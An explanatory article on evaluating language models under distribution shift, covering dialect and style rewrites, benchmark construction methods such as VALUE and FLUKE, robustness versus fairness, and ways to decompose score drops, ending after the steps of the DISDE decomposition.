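# Testing language models under distribution shift: changes of style, dialect, culture, user and topic

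## What counts as a distribution shift for a language model?

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or first test a system and the data it receives later. Such differences arise constantly for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People write to them in many dialects, at every level of formality and about almost anything, while most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) use Standardized English, the variety that schools teach. Researchers test models under distribution shift to find out whether a model that scores well on a benchmark also performs well for the people and subjects the benchmark left out.

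In a short arithmetic problem, John is raising money for a school trip that costs $300. The school will pay half and John has $50, so he needs another $100. A friend might text the same problem as "ok johns trip is 300, school pays half and hes got 50, how much is he short". In African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, the question might be "How much money John be missin' if he got $50". That last wording comes from ReDial, a benchmark of 1,216 existing test questions that speakers of the dialect were hired to rewrite (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*). A fourth version could replace John with Yusra Shah, who needs the money for a class dinner of Sai bhaji, a Pakistani dish. Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) made substitutions of this kind in 1,198 school maths problems for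 *Lost in Cultural Translation*. In one original problem, Lisa and Peter sell 64 chocolate bars, and in the Pakistani version Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell 64 Sai bhaji.

All four versions of the trip problem have the same numbers, calculation steps and answer, so a robust model should answer $100 each time. The wording of its reply can vary, and perhaps should, since someone who writes casually may like a casual answer. Consistency is not enough, because a model that left out John's savings and answered $150 every time would be consistent but wrong.

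### Changes in the questions and changes in the answers

The "distribution" in distribution shift is a probability distribution. Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the correct answers. The distribution P(X, Y) then gives a probability to every pair of an input and an answer. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a survey of how researchers test language systems on new kinds of data, split it into two factors:

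p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor, p(x), is how often a given input turns up. The second, p(y | x), is how probable each answer is given that input. For John's question, p(y | x) is 1 for $100 and 0 for every other answer.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. "Covariate" is statisticians' term for an input variable. The four versions of John's problem are an example. A standard maths benchmark contains few questions phrased like ReDial's, while a homework app may receive many, but the right answer is $100 in both.

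In a conditional shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. The survey's example is the sentence "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A classifier that learned from software reviews to mark the sentence as negative will get the mascara review wrong. Hupkes and colleagues call the shift "label shift" when only p(y | x) changes and "full shift" when p(x) changes too. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "semantic" or "concept" shift and allow the inputs to change as well. "Conditional shift" covers both usages and specifies that p(y | x) changes.

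A fall in score means different things under the two kinds of shift. If every question has one right answer and only the questions have changed, a perfect model's score would not fall. A fall then points to a weakness in the model, or to a rewrite that made the question harder or less clear. Under a conditional shift, no model that receives only the words "it doesn't run" can be right about both products, and Hupkes and colleagues remark that it is then unclear which answer should count as good generalisation. They describe two usual remedies, which are to train the model further on the new data or to add a note to the input about where the text comes from. Putting "mascara review" in front of the sentence makes the two inputs different, which turns the conditional shift into a covariate one.

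Real text can be harder to classify. Whether a remark counts as rude can depend on who wrote it and who labelled it, and neither fact is in the text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, represent such facts by a hidden variable Z. The link between the text, X, and the answer may be the same in the old and new data for anyone who knows both X and Z, but differ for a model that has only X. The model also works on a numerical representation of the text, h(X), and any information missing from h(X) is hidden in the same way. Standard corrections for covariate shift give more weight to old examples that resemble the new data, but they can only use what h(X) contains, so the resulting estimate of accuracy on the new data can be too high. This isn't a problem for John's trip, since the sum is the same whoever asks. For judgements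 of sentiment or politeness, calling a shift "covariate" involves an assumption about the writers and labellers as well as the text.

### Domain, register, formality and dialect

A domain is a body of text with a common topic, genre or source, such as product reviews or legal contracts. A register is the variety of language that suits a situation, and formality is one dimension of it. A dialect is a variety that a regional or social group shares, with its own grammar, vocabulary and conventions.

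These categories overlap, and researchers disagree about where one ends and another begins. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) formally define a domain as a joint distribution over X and Y. They add that a domain can be characterised by features such as topic, style, genre, syntax, register and medium, and concede that the word has no clear and consistent definition. Hupkes and colleagues found studies that used "domain" for telephone calls, for biomedical texts, and for writing in different dialects, namely Standard American English and African American English.

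The properties also change together in text that people produce for their own purposes. One dataset in the study by Calderon and colleagues has government documents as one domain and telephone conversations as another. The two domains differ in topic, formality, medium and sentence structure.

ReDial has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its rewrites use the grammar of the dialect, but many are also chatty. One programming task includes the words "Aight, Listen" and later "feel me?". Lin and colleagues ranked the features that best distinguish the two halves of their benchmark, and the top five were the apostrophe and the words "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". "Up" is there partly because the rewriters replaced phrases such as "encode the answer" with phrases such as "wrap it up". Such changes are probably a mix of dialect and informality, which are hard to tell apart here. Both African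 American English and Standardized English have formal and casual registers, so researchers who want to separate the effects of dialect and formality need questions in all four combinations.

### Shifted from what?

A distribution shift is defined relative to reference data, the unshifted data on which the model's score serves as the baseline. The choice of reference data depends on how the model came to do the task.

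Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. They may then fine-tune it, training it further on labelled examples of a particular task. In one experiment by Calderon and colleagues, a sentiment classifier learns from about 10,000 reviews in one domain, such as books, and then classifies reviews from another, such as airlines. The book reviews are the reference data in this case, and anyone with the file can read them and measure how the airline reviews differ.

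Prompting involves no further training. The user describes the task in the input and may add a few worked examples, which is called few-shot prompting. A shift can then mean that the examples come from one domain and the question from another, as Calderon and colleagues use the term for prompted models. They found that such a shift had a weaker and less regular effect than it did for fine-tuned models, as one would expect with a handful of examples instead of thousands. If the user gives no examples, the input can be shifted only relative to the data that the developer used in pretraining and any later training.

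Outsiders do not know what most large models were trained on. A large sample of the web will contain text messages, a good deal of African American English and some recipes for Sai bhaji, but nobody outside the company can check how much of each. Hupkes and colleagues use a separate category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume the training and test data differ without verifying it. They found that the share of such studies had been growing, mostly among tests of pretrained models without further training, and they thought the field was moving in the wrong direction. Individual researchers had little choice, though, if the developer kept the training data private.

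So "out of distribution" often means only "unlike the usual benchmark". Such shifts are still worth testing, but a fall in score is harder to interpret. Karim and colleagues adapted GSM8K, a set of maths problems that they think was very probably in the models' training data. If it was, memorisation may have raised scores on the original questions, and lower scores on the rewritten ones could reflect the loss of that advantage as well as any difficulty with unfamiliar names. A benchmark can also overstate robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, points out that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal, the form of the interaction or some hidden assumption changes.

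Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on data they know. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on the stories and put typos into a controlled share of the words in its test inputs. The model processed text one character at a time, so a typo could not also change how the text was divided into word pieces. Typos are out of distribution for this model, but it is a toy model, and its behaviour may be a poor guide to how large models behave.

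Another way to identify a shift is to measure how well a large model predicts the text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. For ReDial, Lin and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a perplexity of 9.4 on the questions in Standardized English and 17.5 on those in African American English. For Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium, the figures were 5.9 and 12.5. Both models therefore predicted the dialect questions less well, however much of the dialect was in their training data. But perplexity does not capture everything that makes text difficult for a model. The team also added typos to the Standardized English questions until their perplexity passed that of the dialect questions. At a similar perplexity, both models still did worse on the dialect questions than on those with typos.

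### The GenBench taxonomy

The GenBench survey by Hupkes and colleagues gives a way to record these differences between studies. The 2022 version classifies 619 experiments from 449 papers along five axes, and the journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments. The right-hand column below applies the axes to a ReDial question that a user asks a chatbot without giving any examples. The placement is a judgement, and others might fill in a cell or two differently.

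| Axis | What it records | A ReDial question |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the researchers ran the test: practical use, comparison with human learning, whether the model learned the intended task, or fairness | Fairness, with some practical interest |
| Generalisation type | What has to carry over: recombined parts, grammatical structure, tasks, languages, domains, or solutions free of accidental patterns in the training data | Domain, in the broad sense that includes dialect |
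| Shift type | Which factor changes: p(x), p(y given x), both, or a change that the researchers only assume | Covariate or assumed |
| Shift source | Whether the data are natural, natural but deliberately split, partly generated or fully generated | Partly generated, since people wrote the dialect version for the test |
| Shift locus | Between which stages the shift lies: pretraining, training or testing | Pretraining to testing |

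The shift type has two entries because ReDial allows two comparisons. The first is between a dialect question and its Standardized English original. This shift is covariate by design, because the rewriters kept the answer. The second is between the dialect question and the model's pretraining data, where the shift is only assumed.

### Robustness, consistency and fairness

A model is robust to a shift if its score does not drop much under that shift. It is consistent if it gives the same answer to different versions of the same question. For these tests, it is fair if it serves different groups of people equally well. But Calderon and colleagues note that some papers use "robustness" to mean consistency.

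Suppose a model answers 100 questions in Standardized English and the same 100 in African American English, and gets 80 right each time. It is robust to this shift because its score stayed the same. But the 20 questions it missed in one version may be entirely different from the 20 it missed in the other. In that case, the change of wording alone changed whether 40 answers were right, so the model is far from consistent. A model can also be robust but unfair. Its scores might stay the same when the topic moves from sport to law, while speakers of one dialect get answers ten points less accurate than everyone else's on both topics. If it instead does ten points worse on law for everybody, it treats speakers equally but is not robust.

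Real models showed a similar pattern on ReDial. Lin and colleagues ran their tests between September and December 2024, so the models are now old. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was the only one whose score did not fall by a statistically significant amount. With plain prompting, it answered 48.9% of the questions correctly in Standardized English and 48.0% in African American English. OpenAI's o1 fell from 89.2% to 86.6%, a significant drop. Measured by the size of the drop, Llama was more robust, but a speaker of the dialect would have been better off with o1.

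The small model's steady total also combines changes in opposite directions. Its scores fell a little on the programming, logic and maths questions, but on the 240 planning questions they rose from 2.5% in Standardized English to 6.7% in the dialect, or about ten more correct answers. The team tested for significance with McNemar's test, which takes the pairs in which a model got only one version right and compares the number of failures in each version. If the changes in each direction roughly cancel out, the test shows no significant drop, however many answers changed.

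Fairness also includes cost, which accuracy scores don't measure. In the ReDial tests, Lin and colleagues also instructed some models to restate each question in Standardized English before answering it. Scores generally rose for both the dialect and Standardized English versions, but the dialect questions with restating still scored lower than the Standardized English questions without it. The replies tended to be longer, so a speaker of African American English who pays by the length of the reply would pay more for less accurate answers.

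## How are shifted test sets built?

To test a model under a shift, researchers need questions that differ from the reference data in the respect they care about and in as few others as possible. They can collect new text from another source, or they can rewrite existing questions by paying speakers, using a program that applies grammatical rules, or asking a language model. New text gives a natural shift, meaning one that occurs in text people wrote for their own purposes. The rewriting methods give paired rewrites, in which each question is matched with a reworded version that has the same correct answer.

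### Collecting new text

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (2016), tests reading comprehension with questions about Wikipedia passages. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) introduced further test sets with passages from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews.

This method keeps the task and the form of the answers fixed, but everything else about the text can vary, including its topic, vocabulary, formality and length. The new passages may also be harder to understand, or their answer keys less reliable. To check for this, the researchers also gave the tests to people. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with the answer key. Compared with the original test, the average human score fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times set, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. The newspaper questions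 were therefore about as hard for people as the originals, and the other two sets were slightly harder or slightly less well labelled. Models' scores fell much more than people's on two of the shifts, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain all of the models' drop.

Building a test set from new text takes a lot of work because someone has to write or label an answer for every item, and other people have to take the test to show how hard it is. The most common mistake is to attribute a lower score only to the difference the researcher meant to test. Reddit posts are more casual than Wikipedia, but they also cover other subjects, so a lower score on Reddit does not isolate the effect of informality.

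### Paying speakers to rewrite

Rewriting a test question changes its wording but keeps its content. Rewriters who speak the target dialect can use its vocabulary, spelling and idioms as well as its grammar, and can include expressions that linguists have not recorded.

The typical error is to change more than the dialect. ReDial's rewriters, for example, made many questions chatty. A writer who rephrases a whole question may also drop a fact or clarify a confusing puzzle.

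The main obstacle to having native speakers rewrite text is cost. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), a project to generate conversations in nine national varieties of English, describes this method as effective but too expensive to use on a large scale. It is cheaper to have speakers correct a program's attempt, but they may then stay closer to the program's phrasing than if they started afresh.

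### Applying linguistic rules

Linguists have described the grammar of many English dialects in detail, and a program can use their descriptions to rewrite ordinary test questions in a dialect. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced rules for 11 features of African American English and applied them to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. A parser first labels each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the other words. Each rule then edits the sentence wherever a particular pattern of labels occurs.

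Take the sentence "John's sister doesn't have a ticket" and three of the rules:

1. The parser labels the 's as a possessive ending, and the first rule deletes it. The result is "John sister doesn't have a ticket".
2. The second rule puts present-tense verbs into the form that goes with "I", which gives "John sister don't have a ticket".
3. The third rule adds negative concord, the use of two negative words for a single negation. It checks that "ticket" is the object of a negated verb, and that it is neither a name nor a definite noun. It then produces "John sister don't have no ticket".

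The parser is necessary because the same letters can have different grammatical functions. In "John's late", the 's is short for "is", and a separate rule with its own conditions covers dropping it. Even with a parser, rules can apply too widely. For example, a rule could drop the 's from a brand name such as Reese's Pieces, which should keep it in any dialect.

The finished sentence follows the dialect's grammar but is otherwise the same as the original. A speaker might say "ain't got no ticket" in one conversation but keep the possessive 's when talking to a teacher. The program inserts features wherever they fit, without accounting for who is talking to whom. Ziems and colleagues warn that the resulting density of dialect features may look exaggerated. Linguists have also studied dialects mainly through speech, so the spellings they use may not match what people write. Some speakers who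 checked the VALUE sentences disliked the textbook spelling "dey" for "there are" and suggested "dey're".

To add vocabulary, the team built a word list from tweets. A model trained on the tweets gave every word a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the words it tends to appear with. The team then took a set S of ten known pairs, such as "the" and "tha", and averaged the differences between their vectors:

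c = (1/|S|) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the vectors of the two words in pair i, and c is a direction that roughly separates the two ways of writing. The program treated two other words as counterparts if the difference between their vectors pointed in a direction similar to c. This gave 2,460 pairs, and the team removed bad matches such as "mom" and "gramps" by hand, which left 1,988. When a word has several counterparts, the program picks one at random.

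Some bad matches seem to remain. The published sample pairs "probably" with "def", which is normally short for "definitely". Such a swap could change the right answer to a question about what a sentence implies.

Three African American English speakers from Atlanta checked the grammatical rules by judging each of 2,556 sentence pairs. For every rule tested, at least 91% of the edits were accepted by two or more of the speakers. All three agreed less often, from 58% of the time for the rule that turns "there is" into "it is" or "dey is" to 85% for the possessive rule. To make the test set more reliable, speakers then confirmed each rewrite or replaced it with their own.

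*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 50 dialects and 189 features. It uses eWAVE, an electronic atlas in which linguists rate how common 235 grammatical features are in varieties of English around the world. The program converts these ratings into probabilities. It applies a dialect's obligatory features every time, features of middling frequency 60% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time, and leaves out any that linguists have not recorded in that dialect. In Colloquial Singapore English, "John was scolded by his boss" can become "John give his boss scold". The program cannot add some features because the original sentence lacks the necessary information. For example, a dialect might have different pronouns for groups of two, three and four people, but an original sentence with "they" may not show the size of the group.

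Speakers of ten dialects checked the output, and the team reports accuracy for 92 of the 189 rules. Each of these rules was right more than 81% of the time. The 72 speakers were unevenly spread across the dialects, with 29 for Chicano English and one for urban African American English.

Small error rates also add up when a sentence goes through many rules. If eight rules were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, only about 66% of the questions that passed through all eight would come out fully correct. For Indian English, which has many features to apply, the speakers happened to judge about the same share of transformations correct (66.1%). For Chicano English, which is much closer to Standardized English, they judged 82.7% correct.

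Ziems and colleagues compared the raw questions with versions in which speakers had corrected or removed the faulty changes. BERT, a small Google model from 2018, had an F1 of 77.2 on the original questions, 70.8 on the raw Indian English ones and 72.3 on the corrected ones, so the raw rules overstated the fall by about 1.5 points. The team concludes that rule-made tests give a lower bound on performance in the real dialect. That seems too strong, because the corrected questions began as the program's output, and questions that speakers wrote from scratch might be harder. In the earlier VALUE tests, scores were slightly lower on the speaker-checked sets than on the rule-made ones, though the sets did not contain the same items. Lin and colleagues compared rule-made rewrites directly with ReDial's human ones.

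Rules are best at isolating a single feature. For a rule T, the VALUE team took the items that the rule changed and the model had previously answered correctly, and calculated the share that it then got wrong:

r(T) = items right before and wrong after ÷ items right before

They did this for RoBERTa, a small model of the same kind as BERT, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Changing verb endings made 2.9% of correct answers wrong, and negative concord made 6.9% wrong. The highest figure, 9.1%, was for sentences such as "Won't nothing be enough", but it comes from one error in 11 items. Human rewrites could not provide such figures because they usually change many features at once.

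Once someone has written the rules, applying them to another test takes little work. But the rules rest on decades of fieldwork, and Ziems and colleagues note that other languages have no resource as comprehensive as eWAVE. eWAVE may also be a poor guide to present usage. When Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to rate its features for people writing to a chatbot today, the new ratings matched the originals only 34% of the time. Some of that gap probably comes from the difference between speech and typing.

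### Asking a language model to rewrite

A language model can change vocabulary, grammar and tone together without a hand-written rule for each feature, but nothing guarantees that the content stays the same. The VALUE team tried an early system of this kind, based on OpenAI's GPT-2. Its sentences were more varied than those of their own rule-based program, but it also added some details and deleted others, so the team kept to rules.

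In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used the much stronger GPT-4o and kept the changes small. They wrote a prompt for each kind of change, gave the model items from existing tests, and discarded rewrites that differed from the original by more letters than expected. FLUKE's 17 kinds of change cover spelling, word structure, syntax, meaning, discourse, style and dialect. Three more general tests use old-fashioned words, names and objects from under-represented regions, and longer or shorter text.

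The human checks on the first four tasks had two stages. First, four paid annotators judged whether each rewrite made the intended change and still read fluently. They accepted 93% of the changes of style and 86% of those into Singlish, the Singaporean variety of English used as the dialect, but only 50% of the changes that added a prefix or suffix to a word. Only annotators from Singapore judged the Singlish. In the second stage, annotators did the task themselves on the rewritten item without knowing the original answer, and the team dropped items that people could not resolve. The checking cost €7,233, or roughly a euro for each item in the final tests. For the other two tasks, the team skipped the first stage and did the second themselves.

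The six tasks were:

- deciding whom a pronoun refers to
- spotting a contradiction in a dialogue
- finding names of people, places and other entities
- classifying film reviews as positive or negative
- following instructions with checkable conditions, such as "use 2 bullet points"
- solving the school maths problems of GSM8K

The team tested eight models, from BERT to OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, so the newest date from 2025. Only the five large ones did the last two tasks. Each kind of change had about 100 items per task. The measure is the percentage of items on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

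U = (100/N) · Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

N is the number of items, oᵢ is 1 if the model answered the original version of item i correctly and 0 if it did not, and mᵢ is the same for the modified version. A change from wrong to right counts the same as a change from right to wrong, so U measures consistency. The table gives the average across models for some of the changes.

| Change | Example | Pronouns | Names | Instructions | Maths |
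|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | "Michael" to "MICHAEL" | 7.6 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| Compound word | "new" to "brand-new" | 4.8 | 4.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Active to passive | "Billy beat Tommy" to "Tommy was beaten by Billy" | 26.2 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Negation | "afraid" to "not afraid" | 24.4 | 7.4 | 23.2 | 12.8 |
| Added attitude | "turns her down" to "coldly turns her down" | 6.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
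| Casual style | "a child" to "a kid" | 15.8 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Singlish | "He would not say no" to "He dun wan say no" | 15.8 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| Region | "Anna" to "Dongxin" | 8.2 | 25.8 | 10.8 | 4.0 |

The effect of a change depends on the task. Switching to the passive changed about a quarter of the results for pronouns, presumably because it reverses the order of the two people, but it had little effect on maths. Regional names had the largest effect when the task was to find names, where they helped the models more often than they hurt them. Singlish affected instructions about four times as often as maths, so a maths benchmark would poorly predict how well a chatbot follows instructions in Singlish. Negation is a special case because it often changes the right answer, which makes a model wrong if it repeats its old one.

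Differences of a few points mean little with so few items. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, ran at a temperature of 1, which makes a model choose its words partly at random, so they might have changed some answers even if the question had stayed the same. The other large models ran at 0. For names, the published style scores of the three small models are identical to their scores for changes of length. This looks like a copying error, so the 8.8 may be wrong.

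On the maths problems, where lower scores are better, Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 10.8 in its smallest version, 4.2 in the middle one and 5.5 in the largest. Telling GPT-5 what kind of change to expect did not consistently help.

GPT-4o was tested on text it had rewritten itself, which might have given it an advantage. Otmakhova and colleagues looked for a link between the changes it made well and the changes that didn't hurt its performance, and found none. But this check does not show whether GPT-4o would do equally well on Singlish written by Singaporeans.

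Models have particular trouble rewriting text in other dialects. Oh and colleagues found that even the best models drifted back to standard grammar when told to write in a dialect, so the researchers had a model apply one rule at a time. Models also gave "aubergine" as the Australian word for eggplant, although Australians say "eggplant". An earlier system that combined a model with eWAVE rules produced "Thou have any tips" as Irish English, which Irish annotators found archaic.

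### Checking a paired rewrite

A paired rewrite must have the same answer, information and difficulty as the original, and must sound natural to people who speak the dialect or use the style. A mistake in any of these can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the shift.

To check the answer, someone who understands the new version should solve it without seeing the old solution, as in FLUKE's second stage. In one FLUKE maths problem, a third of the girls "are on varsity" (in a school sports team). GPT-4o changed this to "are not on varsity", so the problem still made sense but needed a new answer. Some tasks can hardly be rewritten at all. One GLUE test asks whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the VALUE team made no speaker-checked version of it because it was unclear how to translate a deliberately ungrammatical sentence.

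Checking the information requires a reader who knows both varieties to compare the two versions line by line. A program can confirm that every number is still there, but it may miss other losses. In one FLUKE problem about blue birds in trees, GPT-4o replaced "blue" with the invented word "sprat" in one place, so readers couldn't tell whether to count those birds. Oh and colleagues describe a faulty example in another system's instructions that taught a model to turn "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained". The new sentence omits the day, which matters only if the question asks for it.

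Difficulty is harder to judge by reading. FLUKE rejected a version of "should not contain any capital letters" that added "or punctuation", since avoiding both is harder, but most cases are less obvious. The best evidence is how well people do on the questions, as with the new SQuAD sets. For a dialect rewrite, those people should be fluent in the dialect, and each should see only one version of a question so that one does not give away the answer to the other.

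Speakers of a dialect, preferably several, should judge whether a sentence sounds natural, because it can follow every rule of the dialect and still be something nobody would say. Agreement among the VALUE annotators was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The team talked with the annotators and found that most of the variation came from different views of what people could say in a given setting, and less from differences in grammar. They therefore asked about grammar and social acceptability separately.

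A language model may be cheaper than these speakers, but it is a doubtful judge of dialects it handles badly. Oh and colleagues asked 17 models to identify the variety of English in a conversation, and the best averaged around 70%. The models often mistook Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. None reached 40% on Canadian English, which is partly understandable because Canadian and American writing are so similar. The conversations were largely model-generated, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, a model that mistakes Irish English for British is unlikely to notice when a rewrite sounds wrong to an Irish reader. It may even prefer the rewrite's mistakes if it learned the same ones as the model that wrote it.

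The table assumes that the researchers have carried out these checks.

| Route | Performance on text people really write | Effect of dialect or style on the same questions | Effect of one feature | Comparison of many dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text | Yes, for that source | No, because the content also changes | No | Only with enough labelled text in each |
| Speakers' rewrites | Partly, since people wrote them for a test | Yes, though dialect and informality may be mixed | Rarely, since many features change together | Yes, at high cost |
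| Linguistic rules | No | Mainly for grammar, at a density that may be unnatural | Yes | Yes, if speakers have checked each dialect |
| Model rewrites | No | Yes, where speakers accept the result | Yes, if the change is small | Doubtful, since quality differs between dialects |

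## How much of a fall in score does the shift explain?

Suppose a model scores 90 on text like its training data and 75 on text from a different source. The second score may be lower because the model handles the new text badly, because the new questions are harder for any model, or because the model memorised some of the old ones. Researchers can separate these explanations, though every method needs more data than the two scores.

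### Source drop and target drop

One useful extra figure is the score of a model that learned from the new text in the first place. Calderon and colleagues call the domain a model learned from the source and the new domain the target, and they use three scores:

- SS: train on the source, test on the source
- ST: train on the source, test on the target
- TT: train on the target, test on the target

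The source drop (SD), the target drop (TD) and the in-domain difference (IDD) are then:

SD = SS − ST
TD = TT − ST
IDD = SS − TT

Adding TD and IDD cancels TT, so the source drop (SD) equals TD + IDD. Most studies report only SD, which combines the fall in score from having trained on other text (TD) with the difference in difficulty between the two domains (IDD).

In one example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 in each case. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, so the target drop is 5 and the other 10 points come from B being harder than A. A model trained on C would score only 70 on C, so the target drop is −5, meaning that training on A prepared the model for C better than training on C would have.

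The signs of the two drops give four scenarios. The last two rows start from C, where the model scores 70.

| Scenario | Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Observed | A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved | C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| No challenge | C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The unobserved scenario is easy to miss because the model's score rises by 15 points when it moves to A, even though a model trained on A would do better still. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the target drop could be negative if a model learns from elementary maths and then takes a graduate test. It can solve the few warm-up problems, while a model trained only on graduate problems might learn nothing because they are too hard.

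To measure all three scores, the team needed domains with enough labelled data to serve as both source and target. They assembled seven tasks with five or six domains each and ran more than 14,000 shifts on 21 models. They fine-tuned small models, such as RoBERTa and T5, and prompted larger ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with examples from the source domain. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

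The classic scenario was the most common for fine-tuned models and made up more than half of the shifts in most tasks. For prompted models, all four scenarios were common. The observed scenario, where the entire source drop comes from a harder domain, was rarer but occurred in half of the tasks. To measure how well difficulty explained the source drop more generally, the team calculated R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another predicts. The table gives R² between the in-domain difference and the source drop, and every figure is an average over models.

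| Task | Average drop, fine-tuned | Average drop, prompted | R², fine-tuned | R², prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 3.45 | 1.29 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.72 | 2.20 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Opinions on particular features of a product | 22.99 | 3.37 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Answering questions | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Writing questions | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
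| Summarising posts | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Writing titles | 1.24 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

In most tasks, then, a large source drop mainly indicated a harder domain. The R² values are somewhat inflated, because SS appears in both the source drop and the in-domain difference. Even if the three scores were unrelated and varied equally, R² would be 0.25. For opinions on product features, R² was only slightly higher, at 0.27, and the fine-tuned models lost 23 points on average, so the shift itself was the main problem in that task.

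On three domains of this task, the best fine-tuned model averaged 74.4 in-domain and 47.2 out of domain, while GPT-4 went from 51.0 to 47.9. GPT-4's score fell far less, but the two models scored almost the same out of domain.

The choice of test sets matters as much as the choice of measure. If researchers use every domain as both source and target, SS and TT have the same average, and so do the source and target drops. If they test only on hard domains, the averages differ. Calderon and colleagues give a made-up example of six shifts among three domains in which both drops average 2.5. In the three shifts towards a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 and the target drop averages under 2. They therefore think that studies built on deliberately difficult "challenge sets" have exaggerated the problem.

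They also prove that the two drops differ in how much they vary:

Var(SD) − Var(TD) = 2 · [Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)]

The source drop therefore varies more whenever a model's score in a new domain follows the difficulty of that domain more closely than the model's score in the source domain. The data fit this, since for most tasks the correlation between ST and TT was around 0.7 or higher, and the correlation between ST and SS was weak or negative. For predicting how a model will do on legal contracts, another model's score on contracts is more useful than the model's own score on news.

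TT is expensive because it requires enough labelled target data to train a second model. With a large commercial model, people outside the company can only change the examples in the prompt, which is a much weaker version of the same comparison.

### The mix of questions and the accuracy on each kind

Part of a drop in score can come from a different mix of easy and hard items. Calderon and colleagues kept the share of unanswerable questions at 20% in every domain of their question-answering task. When they restored the natural shares, which ranged from 5% to 40%, the average drop of their larger RoBERTa model barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.47, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7.

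Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90% of questions about cooking and 60% of questions about tax. If 80% of its questions are about cooking and the rest are about tax, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. If only 40% of a new group's questions are about cooking, accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, although the chatbot is as good at each topic as before. If the new users' questions are also harder for it, so that its accuracy is 85% on cooking and 50% on tax, overall accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.64. The change in topic mix accounts for 0.12 of the total loss of 0.20, and the lower accuracy within topics accounts for 0.08.

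Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write this split in general form. Let ℓ be the model's loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be the average loss on input x in the old and new data, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and new data. Then:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The part in round brackets changes only the mix, and the rest changes only the loss on each kind of input. But how the total divides between them depends on which changes first. If accuracy within topics changes first, while 80% of questions are still about cooking, overall accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.78. Changing the mix then lowers it to 0.64. The same loss of 0.20 now divides into 0.06 from changes within topics and 0.14 from the mix.

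A method called DISDE, for "distribution shift decomposition", avoids choosing an order by making the comparison on inputs common to both datasets. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, define a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs that are frequent in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are how often x appears in the old and new data, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For the chatbot, the shared mix is 64% cooking and 36% tax. DISDE then moves from the old data to the new in three steps:

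1. Keep the old accuracies and move from the old mix to the shared mix. Accuracy goes from 0.84 to 0.792, a loss of 0.048.
2. Keep the shared mix and switch to the new accuracies. Accuracy goes to 0.724, a loss of 0.068.
3. Keep the new accuracies and move from the shared mix to the new one. Accuracy goes to 0.64, a loss of 0.084.

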